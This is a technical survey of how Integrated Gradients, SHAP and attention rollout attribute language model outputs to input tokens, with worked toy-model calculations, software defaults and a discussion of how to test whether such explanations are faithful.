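# Measuring the faithfulness of language model explanations: Integrated Gradients, SHAP, attention rollout and dictionary features compared

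## What a token attribution claims and what makes it faithful

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. For a language model, the parts are words or fragments of words, and the scores usually appear as a heat map over the text. Three widely used methods are Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from an uninformative input to the real one; SHAP, which averages the effect of adding each word to partial versions of the text; and attention rollout, which combines the model's attention weights across its layers. A newer kind of explanation uses dictionary features, which are learned directions inside the model, instead of input words. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model used to reach its output. Researchers have to test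 for this separately, because any of these methods will produce a tidy-looking result for any input.

### From text to output

A language model computes on numbers, so text must first be converted into them. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. For example, one tokenizer splits "spending" into "sp" and "ending" (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*). The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training.

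Most current language models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the steps from there. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feedforward block, which transforms the vector at each position on its own. The attention block contains several attention heads. Each head computes an attention weight $a_{ij}$ for how strongly position $i$ draws on position $j$. The weights for one position are positive and sum to one, and the head adds to position $i$ the quantity

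$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W,$$

where $x_j$ is the current vector at position $j$ and $W$ is a learned matrix. After the last layer another matrix turns the final vector into logits, one unbounded number for each possible output. The softmax function (exponentiate each logit, then divide by the total) turns the logits into probabilities.

Attention weights fall short as token attributions, even though they are attached to tokens and the model uses them. In the formula, each weight multiplies a vector, so a large weight on a short vector has little effect. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, the weights alone don't account for the size of the vectors they multiply. Beyond the first layer, the vector at a word's position also contains information from other words.

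Classifiers and text generators use this machinery differently, and *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) organises its survey of explanation methods around that difference. Encoder-only models such as BERT let every position draw on the whole text. They suit classification tasks, such as labelling a film review positive or negative. Decoder-only models such as GPT-4 let each position draw only on itself and what precedes it. They predict one token, append it to the input and run again. A classifier therefore has one output to explain, while a generator has one per step.

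### What the scores assert

The formal definition of an attribution comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients. For a model $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and a reference input $x'$ that stands for "no information", an attribution is a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$, relative to $x'$. Each $a_i$ is therefore a claim about how much token $i$ contributed to one output for one input, and it depends on how $x'$ represents an absent token.

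Heat maps do not show the reference input, so it is easy to overlook. Sundararajan and colleagues defend its use by observing that people who hold something responsible for an outcome implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened without it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found the same comparison in 26 explanation methods, including SHAP. They traced it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case that has some factor with an otherwise identical case that lacks it. It is clear what it means for a flask to lack a chemical, but not what it means for an otherwise identical sentence to lack a word.

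A prompt from Miglani and colleagues illustrates this dependence: "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". To explain why a model would continue with golf, hiking and cooking, they scored five parts of the prompt using a sampling method closely related to SHAP. A positive score means that the part made the word being explained more probable.

| Part of the prompt | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking |
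|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

A token's attribution score depends on which output is being explained, what replaces the token when it is "absent", and the rest of the input. In the same prompt, "Palm Coast" has a strongly positive score for golfing and a strongly negative one for hiking. To score "Dave" for golfing, the software lets a user replace the name with "Sarah" or with names drawn from a list of common first names. If the model responds only to the gender of the name, and half of the names drawn are men's, using the list gives "Dave" half the score that using "Sarah" does. Both scores are correct. If the input said that Dave was a golf instructor, the model would probably predict golfing almost regardless of the city, so "Palm Coast"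 would contribute little.

An attribution sometimes has to specify more than the output word it explains. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, looked at why GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Standard scores tend to credit the last word, "from", which explains why a verb in "-ing" follows. When they asked why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying", the credit went to "dog". For "barking" instead of "walking", it went to "stop". Attributions also depend on the scale used to measure the output. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied Integrated Gradients to the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same generated tokens, over 120 questions. The rankings of the prompt tokens had pairwise rank correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean an identical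 order.

Nguyen also shows how attribution is affected when a generator's outputs become its inputs. A model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". An attribution for "noir" over all the preceding text puts most of its weight on "Le chien est", because those words help predict the next one. Finding the English word behind "noir" requires a different attribution, which holds the French words fixed and scores only the prompt. This attribution picks out "black". On the 120 questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total score and the question received 25%. These scores measure how much each preceding token helped predict the next one, so they don't show that the question hardly mattered to the answer.

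The choice of reference input also changes the total of the token scores. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both aim for completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the output on the real input minus the output on the reference input. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports that a model's output on a 100-token reference input is 0.07 when every token is the mask token, a placeholder for hidden words in training, and 1.12 when every token is padding, the filler that evens out text lengths. For a text with an output of 3, the scores would add up to 2.93 with the mask reference and 1.88 with the padding reference.

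Even when the input, output and reference input are fixed, methods can disagree over how to divide credit among tokens that work together. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two numbers, the reference input is (0, 0) and the real input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it sets the minimum all along the path from the reference input to the real one. A method that averages over the orders in which the numbers can be added, as SHAP does, gives each number half the credit, because neither can raise the minimum alone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. It cites work by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between explanations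 of the same prediction was below 0.5. The paper's conclusion seems right about definitions but too pessimistic about use, because attributions that divide credit differently can also lead to different expectations about what happens when someone removes a word, and an experiment can test those expectations.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for separating an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons that the model never used, which the paper suggests may be the worst case.

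On Jacovi and Goldberg's view, asking people whether a heat map looks right therefore measures only its plausibility. Anyone who could judge its faithfulness by looking would already understand the model and not need the heat map. Showing that people work better with an explanation than without it doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do well by trusting the model when content words are highlighted, even though the highlights have nothing to do with its reasoning.

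Some evidence suggests that human agreement with an attribution does not predict its faithfulness. *ICE* (2026) compares attributions for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral with human judgements on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with human explanations. The correlation between agreement with humans and measured faithfulness stayed below 0.04 in absolute value. This result covers only one dataset and one kind of word-removal test, but it does not support using human approval as a proxy for faithfulness.

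Jacovi and Goldberg also reject treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the model's process, so it loses information and will deviate from that process on some inputs. Critics can therefore find a counterexample to any method, and Jacovi and Goldberg saw a growing number of papers doing this. They propose asking to what degree a method is faithful for a given model and task, or for a given neighbourhood of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

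*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formalizes this idea. It defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict, within a chosen tolerance, how a given family of interventions (deliberate changes to the input or to the model's internal state) affects a given model. By this definition, the same heat map could be faithful to the effects of masking tokens but not to the effects of deleting them.

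### Why every test is a proxy

Researchers need interventions to test an explanation even when a model is open and they can inspect every weight and intermediate number. There can be billions of these numbers, and none is labelled as a reason for the output. An explanation in terms of words summarizes the arithmetic, and there is no known correct summary to compare it with. Sun (2026) explains in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers therefore assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it.

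Researchers usually estimate the faithfulness of a token attribution by removing the words with the highest scores and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this test relies on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They do not endorse this assumption, and ordinary language often violates it. For example, in a review that calls a film "not bad", the contribution of "bad" depends on whether "not" precedes it.

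When altering the text lowers the model's output, the cause may be the lost information, or merely that the new text is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs in the model's training. Miglani and colleagues note, for example, that changing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast" produces a city name that does not belong in Florida. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same worry about images in 2017. They could think of no empirical test that would separate the side effects of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they argued from axioms, properties that any good method ought to have. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* instead allows only interventions that the model was trained to handle.

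Axioms also don't determine whether an attribution is faithful, because a method can violate one and still identify tokens that matter. On one model, Nguyen measured how far Integrated Gradients scores missed the total that completeness requires and how well their rankings did in a deletion test. The scores missed the total by a wide margin, yet the rankings beat random orderings for 91% of the output tokens. The size of the miss correlated only weakly with performance on the deletion test (−0.26).

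### Faithfulness as prediction

Some researchers start from what an explanation is for. If it captures how a model decides, someone who studies it should be better able to foresee what the model will do on related inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two versions of this test. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output on a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the output and an explanation, and then predict the output after an edit to the input. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the benefit as

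$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the share of correct predictions with or without the explanation. An observer who improves from 70% to 80% has a gain of one third. The observers in their study were language models, and the explanations were sentences in which 18 recent models accounted for their own answers. The gains ran from 11% to 37%, although 5 to 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction.

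Scores on words have done less well. LIME scores words by fitting a simple linear model around the input. In Hase and Bansal's study, students gained about one percentage point from it on film reviews, with a margin of error of nearly ten points. Their ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped, which is another reason to keep plausibility separate. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 predict the yes-or-no answers of two small language models. Averaged over all topics, neither attention nor Integrated Gradients improved on showing no explanation. In Yin and Neubig's study, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 65.6% with one of their "why this instead of that" scores. However, participants saw the explanation of the output they had to guess, which may have given away part of the answer, though Yin and Neubig thought this risk was small for this kind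 of explanation.

The poor results do not show that the token methods are unfaithful. According to Mills and colleagues, an explanation guarantees good prediction if it is both faithful and complete. A heat map can be faithful for one sentence without showing how the model will treat the next. Nor does good prediction show that an explanation is faithful. A short lecture on calculus would help an observer predict a model that is good at calculus, but it would reveal nothing about how the model works.

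Each proxy can fail in its own way, so a careful evaluation uses several, in order. The evaluator first fixes the input, the output and the reference input and computes the scores. They then remove the highest-scoring words and record how far the output falls. For comparison, they also remove the same number of randomly chosen words, because deleting almost anything from a sentence may change the output a little. Next, they repeat the test where the answer is known, such as on a model deliberately trained to rely on one planted word, to check whether the test is reliable. A ranking of Integrated Gradients, SHAP and attention rollout means little until these steps are done, and a claim that dictionary features improve on those methods needs the same checks.

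## Computing attributions with Integrated Gradients, SHAP and attention rollout

Integrated Gradients needs a model's gradients, SHAP needs only its outputs, and attention rollout needs the attention weights from a single run. A model small enough to work out by hand shows what each method does. Its input has four tokens, $p$, $q$, $r$ and $m$, each represented by one number, and its output is

$$F = p\,q^3 + 0.6\,r + 0\cdot m.$$

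The output is 1.6 on the real input, where every number is 1, and 0 on the reference input, where every number is 0. Token $r$ adds 0.6 whatever else is present, $m$ adds nothing, and $p$ and $q$ add 1 in total if both are present and nothing otherwise.

### Integrated Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly. Multiplying each input number by its gradient gives a simple attribution, which works well for linear models. Sundararajan and colleagues show that it can fail for other models, using a function that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. If the reference input is 0 and the real input is 2, the output has risen by 1, but the gradient at the real input is zero, so the score is also zero. In the toy model, the simple method instead overstates the output. The gradients at the real input are 1, 3, 0.6 and 0, which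 add up to 4.6, almost three times the output.

Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference input $x'$ to the real input $x$, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way along the line. In the toy model all four numbers equal $\alpha$ at that point, so the scores are

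$$
\begin{aligned}
p:&\quad \int_0^1 q^3\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 \alpha^3\,d\alpha = 0.25\\
q:&\quad \int_0^1 3pq^2\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 3\alpha^3\,d\alpha = 0.75\\
r:&\quad \int_0^1 0.6\,d\alpha = 0.6\\
m:&\quad \int_0^1 0\,d\alpha = 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The attributions add up to 1.6, as completeness requires. The method also gives the correct score of 1 for the flat function. The function's gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1.

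For a real network, software approximates the integral with a sum over $K$ points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{K}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Too few points give the wrong scores. With five, the toy model's $p$ gets $(0.008 + 0.064 + 0.216 + 0.512 + 1)/5 = 0.36$ and $q$ gets 1.08, so the total is 2.04 instead of 1.6. With 50 points the total is 1.64. Completeness therefore provides a check, since the scores should sum to the difference between the two outputs. If they don't, more points are needed. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear.

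Captum, Meta's open-source attribution library, uses 50 points by default. According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients* page, it places them by the Gauss–Legendre rule, which chooses the points' positions and weights to reduce the error. Two such points would give the toy model's scores exactly. Captum can also report the completeness error, under the name "convergence delta". A small delta is evidence that the sum has enough points, but not that the reference input was a sensible choice.

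Text requires an extra step because each token enters the model as a vocabulary index, and there is no gradient with respect to an index. Miglani and colleagues explain that the software therefore computes gradients with respect to the embeddings. It scores each number in a token's embedding, then adds these scores to get one score per token. The addition preserves completeness, but large positive and negative scores can cancel, leaving a small total for a token that affects the output in several ways.

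Users also have to choose the reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. For text they use embeddings of all zeros. No real text produces this input, but they argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings, so a zero vector is a natural limit. Other researchers use the embedding of a placeholder, such as the padding or unknown-word token. With any reference input, a token that is the same in both inputs scores zero, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. If the toy model's reference input had $r$ at 1, $r$ would score 0 even though the model uses it. In their translation example, Sundararajan and colleagues left the sentence's start and end markers in the reference input, so those markers could receive no credit.

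The straight line is also a choice, and other paths can give different scores. Suppose the path first raises $p$ from 0 to 1 and then raises $q$. The output stays at zero while $p$ rises, so $q$ gets all the credit for their joint contribution. If $q$ rises first, $p$ gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call all such procedures path methods. Every path method satisfies completeness and implementation invariance, which means it gives the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function. They defend the straight line as the simplest path and the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play identical roles and have the same values.

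Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original paper's uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repairs the argument with four sets of axioms, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a class of attribution methods. One set consists of completeness, linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores), dummy (an input the model does not use scores zero) and a condition called symmetric monotonicity. These results don't establish that the straight-line path suits language.

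Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that the straight-line path used by Integrated Gradients is poorly suited to text. The point halfway between the embeddings of "good" and the padding token may have no word near it. A model learns to process the embeddings of real tokens, so its gradients at such a point may have little to do with how it handles text. Sanyal and Ren's method, Discretized Integrated Gradients, replaces the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words.

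The algorithm starts at the real word and works back towards the reference input. At each step it searches the current word's nearest neighbours for an anchor word, then adjusts any of the anchor's coordinates that fall outside the range between the current word and the reference. For example, if the word is at (4, 2), the reference at (0, 0) and the anchor at (3, 2.5), the 3 stays because it lies between 0 and 4. The 2.5 lies outside the range from 0 to 2, so with ten steps the algorithm replaces it with a value one tenth of the way from 2 to 0, which is 1.8. The next point on the path is (3, 1.8), and the search continues from the anchor. Of the algorithm's two versions, Greedy chooses the anchor that needs the smallest adjustment, and MaxCount chooses the one with the most coordinates already in range. The score is the sum of each gradient times the length of its step, so completeness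 still holds, up to the error of the sum.

Sanyal and Ren tested the method on three models and three sets of film reviews. For DistilBERT on the SST2 dataset, Greedy cut the average distance from path points to the nearest word from 0.344 to 0.229. Comprehensiveness, which is how far the output falls when the top-scored words are removed, rose from 0.248 to 0.310. They report better results than Integrated Gradients and other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was RoBERTa on IMDB reviews, where Greedy brought the path much closer to real words (0.708 to 0.484) but comprehensiveness fell from 0.226 to 0.198. For BERT on all three datasets, MaxCount's paths also ran closer to words than Greedy's, yet its comprehensiveness was lower. The new paths often help, but their closeness to words does not seem to fully explain why.

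### SHAP

SHAP avoids points between words by switching whole tokens on and off. It rests on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of token $i$, among $M$ tokens, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

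The bracket is the change in output when token $i$ is added to the tokens in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly those tokens come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the tokens. The Shapley value of $i$ is therefore the average change in output when $i$ is added, if the tokens are added in random order.

In the toy model, $p$ changes the output by 1 if $q$ is already present and by 0 otherwise. The sets that contain $q$ but not $p$ are $\{q\}$, $\{q,r\}$, $\{q,m\}$ and $\{q,r,m\}$, with weights of 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4. The Shapley value of $p$ is therefore

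$$\tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.5.$$

The same calculation gives $q$ a score of 0.5. Token $r$ always adds 0.6 and $m$ always adds 0, so those are their scores. The four scores again sum to 1.6.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and gave a reason for using this rule. They consider explanations that approximate the output as a constant plus one score for each feature present, and they require three properties:

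- Local accuracy: the constant and the scores add up to the output on the real input. When the constant is the output on the reference input, this is completeness.
- Missingness: a feature absent from the real input scores zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's effect rises or stays the same whatever else is present, its score does not fall.

Only Shapley values satisfy all three. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, so it must violate consistency somewhere. In the toy model, replacing $pq^3$ with $pq$ leaves the output the same for every combination of present and absent tokens, so consistency requires the scores to stay the same. The Shapley values stay at 0.5 each, but the Integrated Gradients scores change from 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.5 and 0.5, because the two formulas differ between 0 and 1. A pixel's brightness can take those in-between values, but a word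 is either in a sentence or not, so the consistency requirement is easier to defend for text.

The formula doesn't specify what input the model should receive when a token is absent. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's average output over all inputs that share the features in $S$. Since that average is hard to compute, they suggest assuming that features are independent or, as a further simplification, replacing the absent features with a single typical value. For text, the SHAP library makes a single replacement instead of averaging, using the tokenizer's mask token, or an ellipsis if the tokenizer has none.

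*Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a worked example in SHAP's documentation, shows how much the choice of replacement text matters. A classifier gives "I like this movie." a score of 5.16 in favour of positive. The score falls to 0.60 when two mask tokens replace "like this", but only to 4.22 when an ellipsis does. Removing those words therefore lowers the score by 4.56 or 0.94, depending on the replacement, and any Shapley value for them would be computed from such differences.

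#### Estimating the values

An exact calculation runs the model on all $2^M$ combinations of tokens, which is over a billion for 30 tokens. One way to estimate the values is to draw random orders, add the tokens one at a time in each order and average the changes. Lundberg and Lee's alternative, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted linear regression. It samples sets of tokens, runs the model on each and finds the scores that minimise

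$$\sum_S \pi(S)\Big[v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big]^2,
\qquad
\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

For the toy model, the weights are 1/4 for sets of one or three tokens and 1/8 for sets of two. The weights for the empty and full sets are infinite, which forces the fit to match the outputs on the reference input and the real input. With all 16 sets included, the regression returns the exact Shapley values, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0. The fit still predicts an output of 0.5 for $p$ alone, when the true output is 0, but no other scores with the same total have a smaller weighted error.

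By default, the SHAP library runs KernelSHAP on $2M + 2048$ samples, where $M$ is the number of features. With tokens as features, this is enough to cover every subset of a text of up to 11 tokens, but only about two in a million subsets of a 30-token text. The scores for longer texts therefore change from run to run. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, measured the overlap in top-ranked features between repeated SHAP runs on the same text and found less variation when the features were whole sentences. A ten-sentence review has only 1,024 subsets of sentences, however many tokens it contains.

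A completeness check can't detect this sampling error, because the changes in any single order add up to the full difference between the real and reference outputs. In the toy model, the order $p, q, r, m$ gives the tokens scores of 0, 1, 0.6 and 0. These have the right total, but the scores for $p$ and $q$ are each off by 0.5. The check can't detect sampling error in KernelSHAP either, because KernelSHAP's fit forces the scores to have the right total. Repeating the calculation with a different random seed is a better check.

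Another default can mislead users of KernelSHAP. Since version 0.47, the library has kept only ten features unless the user changes the setting. In a 40-token sentence, at least 30 tokens then score zero, and a reader could easily conclude that the model did not use them.

For text, the SHAP library usually uses a different algorithm, Partition SHAP. It arranges the tokens in a tree of nested groups, divides the credit between the largest groups, and then divides each group's share among its parts. The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. According to the library's documentation, the number of model runs needed for the exact calculation grows with the square of the number of tokens when the tree is balanced.

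The tree can affect the scores. Suppose three words add 1 to the output only when all of them are present. Their Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the tree pairs the first two words, the third word gets 1/2 and the pair splits the other 1/2, so the first two words get 1/4 each. The algorithm also often uses up its allotted model runs before it reaches single tokens. It then gives the whole group one score, according to SHAP's *Partition explainer* page. In the film-review example, the eight tokens of "a 'sci-fi' setting." share one score. An evaluator who removes the highest-scoring tokens one by one has to decide how to split such a score.

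Two estimators that are both called SHAP can therefore give quite different explanations. *SYNTAXSHAP* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) compared several methods by keeping the top-scored half of the words in a sentence and measuring how much probability the model's ten most likely next tokens lost, where a smaller loss is better. For GPT-2 on a dataset of negated sentences, the loss was 0.25 with randomly sampled orders, 0.46 with Partition SHAP and 0.50 with random scores. For the larger Mistral 7B on the same data, both SHAP estimators did worse than random scores. Readers can interpret a paper's "SHAP" results only if it names the algorithm, the filler and the number of runs.

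#### Probability or log-odds

Users also choose the scale of the output. Suppose one word raises the probability of a positive label from 0.5 to 0.9 and another then raises it to 0.98. On the probability scale, the words contribute 0.40 and 0.08. In log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement, they contribute 2.20 and 1.69. A probability near 1 can rise only slightly, so a word that raises it further receives a small attribution on the probability scale. The SHAP library's documentation recommends log-odds on the grounds that SHAP works best on an additive scale and probabilities are not additive.

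The choice between probability and log-odds can change how words rank. One review in the documentation's example calls a film worth the entertainment value of a rental but hardly profound. On the probability scale, "Worth" has the largest absolute score (0.164), ahead of "but" (−0.114) and "nothing" (−0.111). In log-odds, "but" comes first (−1.74), followed by "nothing" (−1.31), and "Worth" (1.25) ranks below both. An evaluator who removes words in order of absolute score would therefore start with a different word on each scale.

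A generator's output is text, so SHAP needs a rule for turning it into a number. Captum uses the log-probability of a chosen continuation, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For commercial models that return only text, SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* substitutes a second model that measures how similar the new output is to the original. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call such rules scalarizers and compare several. To handle long inputs, they score large units first, then smaller ones, and the number of model runs their algorithms need grows only linearly with the number of units.

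The units can also be whole examples in a prompt. Miglani and colleagues gave a model four labelled sample reviews before asking it to classify a new, clearly positive one. They treated each sample as one feature and used the prompt without samples as the reference input. The Shapley values for the answer "Positive" were −0.04, −0.28, −0.21 and −0.04, so every sample made the model less confident in the right answer, including the one that was a positive review.

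Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes from an interpretability research group, recommends gradient methods over SHAP for transformers, on the grounds that transformers cannot represent additive functions. This seems too strong, because the Shapley formula applies to any function, including the product in the toy model. Its scores do not show that $p$ and $q$ work only together, but neither do those of Integrated Gradients.

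### Attention rollout

Information from different tokens mixes across a transformer's layers, which makes it hard to trace attention in the upper layers to particular tokens. Abnar and Zuidema designed attention rollout to address this problem in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Rollout treats each attention weight as the share of information that one position receives from another and traces these shares back to the input.

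A transformer layer adds the result of its attention block to the vectors that entered it, so each position also keeps what it already had. This is the residual connection. If $V$ holds the vectors and $W$ holds the attention weights, Abnar and Zuidema write the result as $V + WV = (W + I)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Halving the sum makes each row add up to one again. For each layer $l$, rollout therefore averages the weights over the attention heads to get $W_l$, mixes in the identity and multiplies the layers together:

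$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1 .$$

The multiplication adds up all the routes by which information can travel from a token to a later position, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows for a two-layer example. The scores are the row of $R$ for the position where the model produces its output. This is a special token at the start of the text in BERT-style classifiers and the last token in generators.

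To apply rollout to the toy model, give it two layers and a fifth position, the readout, from which the model produces its output. In both layers the readout attends to $m$ with weight 0.4, to $r$ with 0.2, to $p$ and $q$ with 0.1 each, and to itself with 0.2. Every other position attends only to itself. Mixing in the identity halves the readout's weights and adds 0.5 to its weight on itself:

$$m: 0.2,\quad r: 0.1,\quad p: 0.05,\quad q: 0.05,\quad \text{readout}: 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6.$$

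Information from $m$ can reach the final readout by two routes. It can enter the readout in the first layer and stay there through the second, or it can stay at its own position and enter the readout in the second layer. The other tokens have the same two routes, so

$$
\begin{aligned}
m:&\quad 0.6\times 0.2 + 0.2\times 1 = 0.32\\
r:&\quad 0.6\times 0.1 + 0.1\times 1 = 0.16\\
p \text{ and } q:&\quad 0.6\times 0.05 + 0.05\times 1 = 0.08 \text{ each}\\
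\text{readout}:&\quad 0.6\times 0.6 = 0.36.
\end{aligned}
$$

These shares add up to 1 whatever the model's output is, so completeness does not apply.

| Token | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| $q$ | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| $r$ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| $m$ | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Readout | – | – | 0.36 |
| Total | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.00 |

The top-ranked input token is $q$ under Integrated Gradients, $r$ under the Shapley values, and $m$ under rollout, although $m$ has no effect on the output.

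Rollout scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a word supports an output or counts against it. They are also the same for every output class. If the toy model had a second output equal to $-0.6r$, Integrated Gradients and SHAP would both give $r$ a score of −0.6 for it. The rollout scores would not change, because the calculation uses neither the output nor its gradient. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) uses gradients to compute separate scores for each class, which is one of several fixes to the method. Rollout also gives the residual connection half the weight in every layer, even if the attention block's output is much larger or smaller than the vector it is added to.

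Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with the unknown-word token and recorded how the probability of the right answer changed. In the final layer, the average rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, they compared the attention scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. These results support rollout over raw attention on one simple task but give little reason to trust either on the sentiment classifier. They did not compare rollout with other attribution methods such as Integrated Gradients.

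Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each token to the readout. In the final layer on the verb task, flow correlated with word replacement as well as rollout did (0.70) and correlated better with gradients (0.61 against 0.54). Flow is much slower, though. For $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, they give a running time on the order of $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow. With 12 layers and 100 tokens, these come to 120,000 and about 14 billion.

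All these experiments used encoders. In a generator, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, which biases rollout towards the start of the text. For example, if a model has three tokens and two layers, and each position spreads its attention evenly over the positions available to it, rollout for the last position gives the first token 0.32 and the second 0.24, even though the last position attends to both equally in each layer. With more layers, the first token's share approaches 1, because the first position can attend only to itself while every other position keeps attending to it. Abnar and Zuidema therefore advise adjusting the weights for the number of positions each one can attend to before using rollout on a generator.

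### Cost and software

The methods differ widely in how much compute they need. A forward pass runs the model once, and a backward pass then computes the gradients. The table shows how many passes each method needs to score a 100-token input for one output.

| Method | Passes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, 50 points | 50 forward, 50 backward | Gradients |
| Shapley values, each random order | About 100 forward | Outputs |
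| KernelSHAP, default samples | 2,248 forward | Outputs |
| Partition SHAP, exact, balanced tree | In the order of 10,000 forward | Outputs |
| Attention rollout | 1 forward | Attention weights |

Integrated Gradients needs the same number of backward passes however long the input is, though each pass takes longer on a longer text. Each generated token needs its own set of passes, so explaining a 50-token answer token by token takes 2,500 backward passes at the default setting. SHAP can reuse its forward passes across the tokens of a fixed answer, because one pass gives the probability of every token in it. Only SHAP works on a model that is available solely through an online interface.

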